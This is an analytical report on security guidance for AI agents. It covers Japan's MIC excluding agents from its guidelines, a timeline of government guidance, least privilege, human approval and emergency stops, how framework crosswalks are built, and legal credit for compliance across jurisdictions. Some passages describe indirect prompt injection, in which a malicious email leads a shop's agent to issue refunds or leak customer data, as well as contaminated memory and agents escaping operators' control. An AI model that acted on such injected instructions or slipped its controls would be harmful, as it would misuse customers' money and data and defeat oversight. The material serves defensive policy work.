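The AI Security Subcommittee that drafted MIC's guidelines said it made the exclusion because agent technology was developing so fast that it was difficult, for the time being, to settle on the threats and countermeasures specific to it. A footnote refers readers to the subcommittee's summary of OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, which contains a threat model for agents. The subcommittee therefore had a list of threats but did not treat it as settled. It also expected agents and MCP to create threats more serious than those in the guidelines, or different in kind, and hoped that MIC would add to the guidelines when necessary.

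Cisco called the exclusion of agents a logical contradiction, because MIC's own introduction presented agents' growing autonomy as a new threat. It also argued that the guidelines' system diagram already covers the basic elements of an agent, since it includes an orchestrator, the software that connects a language model to other systems. Cisco said MIC only had to imagine a loop that feeds the other systems' output back to the orchestrator, without redrawing the diagram. It added that the guidelines covered RAG in detail but omitted agents, the other main use of language models, leaving companies without advice on the risks of autonomous operation.

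MIC repeated its reason and promised to watch developments with other ministries. It answered the point about the diagram separately, in its replies to Fujitsu, which had also noticed that an orchestrator sounds like part of an agent. MIC cited its glossary, in which an orchestrator manages a workflow following a predefined plan, while an agent perceives its environment, reasons about it, and makes its own decisions to reach a goal.

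This distinction is clearly defined but not much help to the shop. If a programmer has fixed the steps (read the email, find the order, write a reply), the system has an orchestrator and MIC's advice applies. If the model chooses the same steps itself, the system is an agent and the advice does not apply, although the permissions and the malicious email are identical. Four months later, IPA's trainees concluded that generative AI and agents were becoming harder to distinguish, and that the degree of autonomy matters more in practice. They define an orchestrator as something that can coordinate several agents, which is hard to reconcile with MIC's glossary.

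Palo Alto Networks objected on different grounds. It cited OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications as evidence that businesses were already deploying agents and that the risk had shifted from flaws in single inputs and outputs to failures in how a system behaves over time. It wanted MIC to make agents a main subject of the next guidelines, with controls on their identities, permissions, tools and communications. MIC said it would use the comment as a reference for future policy.

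Other comments on agents ranged from a request for a short note to a call for an urgent halt, but the exclusion stood.

| Who asked | Request | MIC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Give minimum points to note on agents as reference information, drawing on three OWASP documents | Agents remain outside the scope |
| PwC | Mention that agents should keep to the permissions of the user who made the request as they pass tasks on | Agents remain outside the scope |
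| Japan Association of New Economy | Publish advice on new technology such as MCP as early as possible | Will consider it as needed |
| An individual | Halt the use of generative AI and agents urgently | Agents remain outside the scope |

Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both sell AI security products and mentioned them to MIC. Cisco recommended its own security framework, which it has built into its AI Defense product. Palo Alto Networks linked to a page that maps its products to OWASP's agent list. Both would benefit if the government told companies to protect their agents. This commercial interest is a good reason to be cautious about Palo Alto Networks' preference for one integrated defence over separate tools. It matters less for Cisco's argument about the diagram, which anyone can check.

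MIC's reason for leaving out AI agents was stronger than its critics allowed, because it concerned threats specific to agents, some of which were new. But it did not justify leaving out the whole subject. Under Fujitsu's proposal, MIC could have published the general precautions and marked the rest as provisional. Instead, MIC gives Japanese companies with agents a definition borrowed from OWASP and mentions OWASP as a source on new threats, but offers no advice on the agents themselves.

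### How far governments were behind

The ministry covered agents in separate guidance. MIC and METI published version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026, four days after the security guidelines came out, according to Kitahama's *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026), from a Japanese law firm. Version 1.2 defines an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously towards a particular goal. The security guidelines cite version 1.1, which version 1.2 replaced.

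A further update to Japan's AI Guidelines for Business is due in March 2027. An MIC panel began work on the update on 30 October 2026 with a proposal to reorganise the measures for agents and for AI in robots, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The measures, listed separately for developers, providers and users, include minimising permissions and stopping a system when something goes wrong.

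NIST proposed overlays for single agents and groups of agents in August 2025, six months after OWASP's threat guide and four months before its Top 10. NIST describes both as able to understand context, reason, plan, adapt and carry out tasks, and says groups can also coordinate. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February NIST began an initiative on agent standards.

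The security agencies issued advice that companies could use. On 1 May, CISA and its foreign partners released guidance on adopting agents securely, according to an automated briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, *CISA and International Partners Release Guidance on Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Britain's NCSC had issued interim guidance by late August, which is summarised in 三村's *英NCSC、AIエージェントのサイバーリスク管理を提言 サンドボックス・常時監視・緊急停止を重視* (2026). On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published joint guidance on agents that escape their operators' control, according to 三村's *米NIST・NSA・CISA、暴走するAIエージェントの事故対応指針を公表 監視・緊急停止・証拠保全など10項目* (2026).

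The table counts calendar months from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

| Date | Body | Publication | Months after OWASP's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OWASP | Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations | 10 before |
| August 2025 | NIST | Proposal for agent overlays | 4 before |
| December 2025 | OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 0 |
| December 2025 | NIST | Draft Cyber AI Profile, which recommends least privilege for agents | 0 |
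| January 2026 | CAISI | Request for information | 1 |
| February 2026 | NIST | Agent standards initiative | 2 |
| March 2026 | MIC and METI | AI Guidelines for Business 1.2 | 3 |
| May 2026 | CISA and partners | Guidance on adopting agents | 5 |
| July 2026 | IPA's trainees | Handbook | 7 |
| August 2026 | NCSC | Interim guidance | 8 |
| October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | Guidance on loss of control | 10 |
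| March 2027 (planned) | MIC and METI | Updated AI Guidelines for Business | 15 |

How far government guidance lagged behind OWASP's list depends on what counts as guidance. NIST stated the basic principle in the same month as the list. Practical advice from government agencies followed five to ten months later. NIST had proposed its detailed controls four months before the list came out, but in December 2026 they were at least twelve months behind it, with no draft published.

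Counting from OWASP's threat guide instead would add ten months to each delay. Some of the difference in timing reflects the amount of work, because OWASP's Top 10 ranks risks, while an overlay has to fit into a catalogue that federal agencies must apply.

MITRE and ETSI don't fit in the table. MITRE lists attacks on agents in the same ATLAS catalogue as other attacks and adds to it over time, so no single date would be a fair comparison. ETSI's EN 304 223 applies to AI systems in general. The standard would require the shop to limit its agent's permissions, but none of the four scenarios in ETSI's implementation guide is about an agent.

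### Least privilege

The most widely shared recommendation is to limit what an agent can do. It appears in OWASP's advice on excessive agency, NIST's draft Profile, the NCSC's interim guidance, the October guidance from the US agencies and MIC's plans for March 2027.

The differences are in how far each text goes. NIST's draft stops at separate permissions and the general principle. The NCSC adds identities used only by AI, so that an investigator can distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's. IPA's trainees go into more detail:

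- Give the agent read-only access to databases where possible.
- Restrict which functions of a tool it can use, and what it can enter into them.
- Pass on only the permissions a task needs when one agent delegates to another.

The shop's agent, for example, could be allowed to read orders but have to request refunds through a separate payment service that limits the amount. A malicious email could still cause a refund within that limit. IPA's trainees acknowledge that restricting permissions does not stop misuse of those that remain. They also warn that some suppliers do not offer controls precise enough to restrict individual tools and inputs.

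### Human approval

The 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications already recommended human approval for high-risk actions. IPA's trainees list four such actions: making a payment, sending data outside the organisation, changing system settings and replying to a customer. Other actions can run automatically, which avoids the approval fatigue that a commenter had described to MIC. MIC gave similar advice in its annex, but wrote it for orchestrators.

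Approval also fails when the approver doesn't understand the request. The trainees note that an employee may accept a database command without knowing what it will do. They suggest describing the action in plain language and involving the IT department in technical decisions. So the shop's approval screen should show "Send £80 to a new bank account" instead of the command.

The handbook requires approval before an agent sends data outside, but omits this step from its recommended measures against information leaks. A reader who consulted only the pages on leaks could miss the step that would have stopped the shop's agent from sending a customer's address to a stranger. Anyone using the handbook for an agent should add approval to the measures against leaks.

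### Stopping an agent

An emergency stop matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can keep acting after it has gone wrong. The NCSC recommends one alongside round-the-clock monitoring and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment). It also advises organisations not to rely only on the model's built-in safety mechanisms.

The October guidance from the US agencies covers what happens before and after an agent is stopped. Its ten practices fall under preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and 三村 lists preserving logs and setting conditions for restarting among the main points. If the shop stopped its agent halfway through a batch of refunds, it would need the logs to find out which customers had been paid, and a rule for when the agent could resume. The guidance extends beyond AI security in the strict sense, because an agent can escape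 control without an attacker.

The spending limits in OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications can also stop an agent that keeps repeating a failed task. IPA's trainees give the example of a market research agent that needs an administrator's approval to continue once its monthly bill passes 500,000 yen. A spending limit is easy to set up and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the agent is misbehaving, but it would not catch an agent that leaked a customer database while staying under the limit.

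### Has the early advice lasted?

So far, governments have kept most of the early general advice and extended it, especially on what to do after something goes wrong. By the end of January 2026, Palo Alto Networks had recommended dedicated identities, least privilege, monitoring and limits on tools to MIC. The NCSC's August guidance also included identities, least privilege and monitoring, and added sandboxing and an emergency stop. PwC's warning about permissions passing between agents appeared in more detail in the IPA handbook six months later.

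This is weaker evidence against MIC than it seems. Least privilege and monitoring are much older than language models, so the fact that they have lasted is little evidence of whether the threats specific to agents had settled. Altered tool descriptions and contaminated memory are better tests. IPA's trainees cover both, and warn that contaminated memory may change an agent's behaviour too gradually to trigger an alarm based on sudden changes. But less than a year of guidance is too little to show that this material will last.

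The trainees cite a 2025 study in which every language model tested failed to separate instructions reliably from the data it was reading. This failure makes indirect prompt injection possible, and it explains why so much of the guidance concentrates on limiting the damage. If developers solved the problem, organisations could safely relax some of the restrictions and give agents more freedom. The trainees advise organisations to follow the research but not to depend on it.

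Several authors have planned for their guidance to be revised. The NCSC calls its guidance interim, OWASP puts the year in its list's title, and IPA's trainees give their handbook a two-year expiry date. MIC could have used any of these methods in March 2026 instead of leaving agents out of its technical guidelines. Its planned 2027 update is to the general AI Guidelines for Business, and it has given no date for adding agents to the technical guidelines. Japanese engineers will therefore probably need OWASP or the IPA handbook for some time.

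## How mappings between frameworks work and where they fail

A Japanese company that uses OWASP's advice on agents may still have to show a European customer how that advice relates to EN 304 223. A mapping records which items in one document correspond to items in another, which can save much of this work. A crosswalk is a mapping laid out as a table. NIST, J-AISI, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have published mappings that cover AI guidance. But a link between two items can mean that they require the same thing, or only that they cover the same subject.

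### What a link asserts

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for mappings that involve its cybersecurity and privacy publications. It criticizes many existing mappings for leaving out how the linked items are related. In its example, a mapping links a standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2 (Account Management) in SP 800-53 without showing whether the two are equivalent, whether one is part of the other, or whether one has to come first, so a reader still has to read both.

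Under NIST's method, experts first write down who the mapping is for, why those people need it, which kinds of items it compares and in which direction, and how complete it will be. They then choose a mapping style, compare the items in pairs and record a reason for each link.

| Style | What a link asserts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | The two items are related in some way | Pointing readers to more information |
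| Supportive | One item helps to achieve the other, for example as a necessary part or a prerequisite | Matching measures to the requirements they help to meet |
| Set theory | How far the contents of the two items overlap | Comparing two editions, or two similar standards |
| Structural | One item is part of the other | Showing a framework's own hierarchy |

Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a crosswalk by deleting the descriptions of how the items are related. The reverse requires repeating the comparison, because a crosswalk doesn't record those relations. Scarfone and colleagues count informative references as crosswalks, so when NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile cites OWASP beside an outcome, the citation means only that the two are related in some way.

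A missing link is also weak evidence that two items are unrelated, because the mapping may have left out a weak relationship. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relationships, since a mapping that included every faint one would be useless.

### The five set relations

The set theory style treats each item as a set of requirements. Each number in the table stands for one requirement.

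| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | A = {1, 2}, B = {1, 2} |
| Subset | B has everything in A and more | A = {1}, B = {1, 2} |
| Superset | A has everything in B and more | A = {1, 2}, B = {1} |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, but each has something the other lacks | A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} |
| No relationship | A and B share nothing | A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} |

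The right label depends on whether the expert compares the wording of the two items, their meaning, or the result of carrying them out. NIST calls this basis for comparison the rationale. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 1.1 and its Privacy Framework have nearly identical sentences about managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The two sentences intersect when compared by wording but are equal when compared by meaning, provided that the two words mean the same thing in both documents.

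None of the five relations in a set mapping covers contradiction, so two logging rules with incompatible deletion dates might appear as an overlap. The supportive style has a label for contradiction, "contrary".

Mappings cannot be reliably chained together. If one table links EN 304 223 to SP 800-53 and another links SP 800-53 to a third document, a company cannot assume that following EN 304 223 meets any of the third document's requirements. Suppose document A requires staff training and access limits, B requires access limits and logs, and C requires logs and backups. A overlaps B, and B overlaps C, but a company that has met only A's requirements has met none of C's.

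Some combinations do carry over, as working through the possible sets shows.

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
| Subset | Subset | Subset |
| Subset | No relationship | No relationship |
| Intersects | Subset | Subset or intersects |
| Subset | Intersects | Subset, intersects or no relationship |
| Intersects | Intersects | Any of the five |
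| Subset | Superset | Any of the five |

The last row applies whenever two narrow items link to the same broad one. If A = {1}, B = {1, 2} and C = {2}, the links from A to B and from B to C are both correct, but A and C have nothing in common.

Even the inferences in the safe rows hold only if every link has the same rationale. Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions.

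### Mapping one provision

Provision 5.1.2-6 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires Developers and System Operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function, and to assess the risks of those permissions. It is a good test of mappings between frameworks because it is short and most of the guidance has something similar.

The closest SP 800-53 control is AC-6 (Least Privilege). Under AC-6, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The closest control in the AI Exchange is "least model privilege", which OWASP's *General controls* defines as minimising what a model can do, in case someone manipulates it or it makes a mistake.

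| | What the item asks for | EN 304 223, 5.1.2-6 | SP 800-53, AC-6 | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit the AI system's permissions to what it needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Assess the risks of those permissions | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Limit the access of human users | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Act only with the rights of the person served | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | Enforce the limits outside the model, not in its prompt | No | No | Yes |
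| 6 | Reduce permissions when untrusted material arrives | No | No | Yes |

In a comparison by meaning, the provision is {1, 2} and AC-6 is {1, 3}, so the provision *intersects with* AC-6. An organisation with only AC-6 in place still has to assess the risks of the permissions. SP 800-53 has a separate control for risk assessment, RA-3, so a fuller mapping would link the provision to both AC-6 and RA-3.

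The AI Exchange's control is {1, 4, 5, 6}, so the provision *intersects with* that too, and the risk assessment is again uncovered. This label is less certain because OWASP tells readers to consider risk when they set permissions, but does not ask for an assessment of each permission. A more generous expert could count that as enough and call the provision a subset of OWASP's control.

The gaps in the other direction matter more for the shop's email agent. If the shop limited the agent to the order database and assessed the risk, it could reasonably claim to meet the provision. But the agent could still open any customer's orders, which Element 4 would prevent.

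The table also simplifies OWASP's control, which runs to several pages and covers subjects such as delegation between agents. A set relation doesn't show how binding an item is or whom it binds, so "intersects" is the right label for both pairs even though the three items differ in these respects.

### The crosswalks between NIST and Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and NIST produced two crosswalks between the AI RMF and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. According to J-AISI slides, the crosswalks are meant to confirm how the two documents relate. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* dates the terminology crosswalk to 29 April 2024 and the concepts crosswalk to 17 September 2024. DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI RMF and AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) places the Japanese publication of the concepts crosswalk ten days later.

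NIST's *Crosswalk 1* places US and Japanese definitions of AI terms side by side. Both countries define security by confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Japanese text calls for reasonable measures given the current state of technology and adds that nobody can remove every vulnerability. It does not clearly mention resilience, and it does not define explainability, interpretability or privacy. The AI RMF does not define "human-centric", one of Japan's guiding principles.

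NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares how the documents treat 39 topics and reports "No differences noted" for 33 of them. The other six include:

- **Adversarial attacks:** both documents treat them as a risk, but the AI RMF also emphasises red teaming.
- **Pre-trained models:** the Japanese guidelines go further on security, including how to detect and remove poisoning.
- **Retiring a system:** the AI RMF concentrates on doing it safely, and the Japanese guidelines on what to tell the people affected.

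According to a footnote, 33 of the 39 items in the concepts crosswalk agree only in the sense that nobody identified a major conceptual difference. The 33 include "Secure and Resilient", although the terminology crosswalk found no clear mention of resilience on the Japanese side, and "Explainability and Interpretability", which the Japanese guidelines do not define. The findings are compatible, because a document can discuss a subject without defining it. But a reader who saw only the concepts crosswalk would overestimate the agreement.

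The row on security also seems to contain a mistake. It cites the eighth of Japan's guiding principles (Part 2.C of the guidelines), which is on education and literacy, and omits the fifth, which is on security. The crosswalk cites the security principle only under "Risky Emergent Behavior". The security row does include some of the security items in the appendices, so a reader would still find relevant advice there.

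### Links that are too coarse

Some rows are too broad to be useful in practice. In the governance row, J-AISI and NIST link all 19 subcategories of the AI RMF's Govern function to several parts of the Japanese guidelines, including one entire appendix. A company that has met one subcategory cannot tell which Japanese advice it has followed.

The revised crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on managing AI risk, has the same weakness. It maps the whole Govern function to ten entries from the ISO standard without saying how any of them relate to it. NIST publishes the crosswalk on behalf of INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology.

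A Korean crosswalk is better designed. According to NIST (2024), it lists the AI RMF subcategories related to each of 67 verification items in a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI. Meeting an item doesn't necessarily satisfy the related subcategories, but someone who has completed a check can see which ones to look at next.

### Linking through a hub

Connecting ten standards directly to one another would take 45 mappings, while connecting each to a shared list would take ten. OWASP's Open Common Requirement Enumeration (OpenCRE) uses such a list. *OpenCRE* describes a catalogue of common requirements, links from each requirement to sections of many standards, and a tool for analysing gaps between standards. The Cloud Security Alliance lists ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 among the linked documents, and has also connected its own cloud controls.

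The links for AI are newer. When OWASP, NIST and others formed the MOSAIC group in April 2026, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy on OpenCRE to link the participants' terms and controls. The taxonomy was still in beta, according to the SANS Institute.

A hub saves work by chaining mappings, so it has the problem in the last row of the chaining table. The AI Exchange's control on least model privilege links to a common requirement called "Model action privilege minimization". OpenCRE lists an ENISA recommendation to assign permissions by role and a MITRE ATLAS mitigation for agents that serve a single user under the same requirement. An organisation could follow the ENISA recommendation without implementing the ATLAS mitigation. OpenCRE would help it find both, but listing them together doesn't show that they are equivalent.

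OWASP's mappings to ISO standards are more useful because they also note what the linked control leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, only partly covers the AI Exchange's oversight control, because it deals with human oversight but not automated checks. OWASP says the ISO 27002 control on privileged access "fully" covers least model privilege, but adds that organisations must allow for unwanted model behaviour. With that qualification, the relationship probably does not count as equal under NIST's definitions.

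### What a coverage figure counts

The Cloud Security Alliance compares each control in its AI Controls Matrix with another framework, explains its judgement and records any gap. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) gives the resulting counts for the 247 controls in the July 2026 edition. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Coverage, full matches only | Coverage, with partial matches |
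|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, a German catalogue for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 | 85% | 99% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 | 59% | 98% |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 | 28% | 58% |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 | 20% | 66% |
| NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 | 7% | 55% |

A seller could truthfully advertise 7% coverage for the AI RMF by counting only full matches, or 55% by including partial ones. The choice also changes how frameworks rank, since AIUC-1 covers more of the matrix than the AI Act does if only full matches count, but less if partial matches are included.

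The Alliance's own ratings also depend on more than these numbers. It rates both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as having "High" alignment, despite AIUC-1's 104 full gaps. Bregkou explains that 97 of those gaps concern ordinary matters, such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other standards. That reason is sensible, but a buyer who saw only the rating would not know that those 97 controls still needed attention.

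The percentages are also shares of the Alliance's controls, not of the AI Act's duties. A document that contains only four of another's 100 requirements is fully covered by the longer one but covers just 4% of it. A company that had implemented the whole matrix therefore could not tell from this table how much of the Act it had complied with.

Averages also hide how many controls are incomplete. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates that SP 800-53 covers an earlier edition of the matrix at an average of 74.4%. Only 37 of the 243 controls (15%) count as fully covered, and "full" starts at 85%. Another 161 are rated "substantial", 43 partial and two weak. If ten controls are each three-quarters covered, all ten still need work.

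The scores for individual controls are more informative than the average. Open Security Architecture's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* explains that each score comes with a reason and a statement of what SP 800-53 lacks. Security teams need those statements, which the average leaves out.

### Editions and upkeep

A mapping links particular editions, and it starts to go out of date when either document changes.

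| Mapping | Made by | Editions linked | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan crosswalks | J-AISI and NIST | AI RMF 1.0 and the Guidelines of April 2024 | NIST lists no later version |
| OpenCRE | OWASP volunteers | Varies by standard | Active; AI links in beta in April 2026 |
| AI Controls Matrix mappings | Cloud Security Alliance | Matrix 1.1 with five frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and AIUC-1 for the second quarter of 2026 | Updated July 2026 |
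| SP 800-53 coverage analysis | Open Security Architecture | SP 800-53 Revision 5 and matrix 1.0.3 | Behind the current matrix |
| NIST's online references | NIST and outside experts | Varies by entry | Depends largely on who submitted the entry |

The last row covers the National Online Informative References programme (OLIR), which NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) describes as a standardised way to express how documents relate. Experts on an outside document can submit a mapping between it and a NIST publication, using templates for three of NIST's mapping styles: crosswalk, supportive and set theory. NIST then publishes the mapping in a form that people and software can read. OWASP or ETSI could use OLIR to specify how the items in each link relate, which is missing from the references in EN 304 223 and the draft Profile.

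The US–Japan crosswalks are the most obviously dated, because MIC and METI have since added a definition of AI agents in version 1.2 of the Guidelines, and NIST is revising the AI RMF. The Alliance has kept its mapping more current. *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping* (Reavis, 2025) introduced a mapping for the matrix's first version, and the Alliance issued a new mapping within a year.

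An edition can also change without an obvious change of name. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has been at Revision 5 since 2020, but it carries a notice of a minor release on 27 August 2025 that added one control and two enhancements. An older mapping to "Revision 5" lacks all three, although its label is still correct.

OWASP's volunteers have updated the AI Exchange's links to match the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications but left out the year, so the links are as ambiguous as the draft Profile's citation of LLM03. According to the AI Exchange's entry on disguising training data, ISO/IEC standards do not cover the subject yet, but this needs rechecking now that ISO/IEC 27090 is out.

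The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* shows that these problems are easy to avoid. It links AC-6 to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, labels the relation "Protects", and identifies the edition as ATT&CK 8.2, so readers can see that the edition is old.

### Checking a mapping

Publishers of mappings have them reviewed. NIST recommends that other experts look at a sample before the main work begins, to reduce individual bias. The Cloud Security Alliance opened its drafts for public review in summer 2025. It asked reviewers of its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* (2025) to check accuracy and completeness, and kept its *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) open until 15 August. NIST's staff check the AI RMF crosswalks they list, but the listing conditions require crosswalks to be accurate only about the AI RMF. NIST also says that a listing is not an endorsement and does not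 imply that either document fully covers the other.

Review can catch mistakes but does not measure how many remain. Bregkou reports the Alliance's final counts without saying how often reviewers disagreed with them. A proper test would compare the answers of two experts who mapped the same items separately.

Most pairs of items are unrelated, so two experts can agree on most pairs while disagreeing on most of the links. Suppose they each consider the same 100 pairs and link eight of them, but only four of their links are the same. They agree on those four and on the 88 pairs that neither linked, which is 92% agreement. But they agree on only four of the 12 pairs that at least one of them linked, or a third. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who relies on the links.

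The same test would work for mappings made by language models. OpenCRE's software has settings for a model that helps to align texts and for embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar texts. OWASP gives no accuracy figures for either on the project's page. The similarity score between two controls is the same in both directions, so it can suggest that they belong together but cannot show which one contains the other. A company that has implemented one of them needs to know whether it is the narrower one.

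## Meeting several frameworks at once

A mapping can show that two documents overlap, but not whether following either one will satisfy a court, a regulator or a customer. Voluntary guidance gains legal force when a law gives companies credit for following it or a buyer writes it into a contract, and both vary by country.

Suppose a 200-person company in Texas sells a document-search assistant to customers in the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. A customer's employees ask questions, and the assistant finds the relevant files and writes an answer. The company hosts the assistant but built it on another firm's language model.

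### Legal credit in the United States

No general US law requires private companies to follow NIST's AI guidance, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions in its overlays as they like. Even so, the consultancy KPMG expects in *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) that regulators and others may treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence. A customer who sued after a leak could ask why the company had ignored a high-priority outcome, though for now the company could reply that the Profile is only a preliminary draft.

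Federal contracts create binding duties. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has issued a new contract clause on AI as a deviation from its existing regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The June draft covered only contracts in which a language model processes government data, but its duties were more detailed than before, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026). If GSA kept that scope, the clause would apply to the company as soon as an agency used the assistant to search agency files under a GSA contract.

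Federal buyers also have to ask vendors how a language model was built, trained and modified, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A vendor can answer only if the model's developer shares that information.

Texas gives small companies a more direct reason to follow a framework. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code, Chapter 542. Cybersecurity Program* (2025) applies to businesses with fewer than 250 employees that hold sensitive personal information. If such a business had a qualifying security programme at the time of a data breach, people harmed by the breach can claim compensation for their losses but not exemplary damages, which are meant to punish. The programme a business needs depends on its size.

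| Employees | Scale of the programme |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Simplified, including password policies and staff training |
| 20 to 99 | Moderate, including the basic group of the CIS Controls, a common list of safeguards |
| 100 to 249 | The full requirements of a recognised framework |

The recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and SP 800-53, the ISO/IEC 27000 series, and SOC 2, a type of audit report that American customers often request. None of the named documents is specific to AI. ISO/IEC 27090 is numbered in the 27000 series but contains no requirements to conform to. EN 304 223 could count only under a final category of "other similar frameworks". The company would therefore have a stronger claim to the protection if it conformed to ISO/IEC 27001, which contains requirements. It would lose the protection once it had 250 employees.

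Texas's AI law gives companies only limited credit for following a framework. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code, Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans developing AI for certain harmful purposes, such as unlawful discrimination. A company can avoid liability if it finds a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, but compliance alone is not a defence. A company that finds the violation by red teaming gets the same protection without following any framework. The law matters little for AI security, because a leak caused by prompt injection is not one of the banned acts.

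Legal credit can also disappear. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required risk programmes aligned with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The state repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and its replacement drops that requirement, according to LawFuel (2026). The replacement also removes the old Act's affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin still expects businesses to use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. That is a sensible use, but a company that bought a certificate mainly for the Colorado defence would have wasted its money.

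### The United Kingdom and Japan

No UK statute gives companies credit for following the AI Code of Practice or EN 304 223, but public buyers can ask for either in a contract. Central government already requires Cyber Essentials, a basic security certification, for many contracts that involve personal data. The company's main binding duty comes from UK data protection law, which requires security appropriate to the risk. Following the Code would help show that the company had met this duty, but a regulator could still disagree.

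Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy and the government must prepare guidelines, but the Act has no fines. The AI Guidelines for Business, which are older than the Act, remain voluntary, as do MIC's technical guidelines, but Japan's personal information law binds the company.

Japanese customers may still want MIC's measures, which could help them to keep trade secret protection if the assistant leaked their confidential designs.

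### Presumption of conformity in the EU

In the EU, some standards can do more than serve as evidence. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. A document-search assistant is not usually high-risk, but it would be if the company sold it for screening job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it did this because standards and national authorities were running late. Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new rules, as long as their design does not change significantly. This exemption may not last long for an AI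 company, because replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

A provider can show that it meets Article 15 in any way that works, but a harmonised standard makes this easier. The process has four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard that supports the law.
2. The standards organisation adopts it.
3. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.
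4. Authorities presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof, so authorities have to disprove conformity. Suppose the company sells a recruitment version of the assistant in 2028 and an authority questions its security. If the company can show that it followed a cited standard, it does not have to persuade the authority that its defences are good enough. The authority has to find out what is wrong, and might still succeed.

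The third step is essential because standards organisations could in theory adopt standards that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", as Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*. The legal benefit therefore depends on the Commission's review. Under Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the benefit is also limited to the requirements that the standard covers.

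In early December 2026, no standard gave a presumption of conformity with the security requirements of Article 15.

| Document | Status | Presumption for security under Article 15? |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, on quality management | Cited in the Official Journal | No; it supports Article 17 |
| prEN 18282, on cybersecurity | Draft | Only if the Commission cites the final version |
| EN 304 223 | Published, but not cited for the Act | No |
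| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, but not cited for the Act | No |

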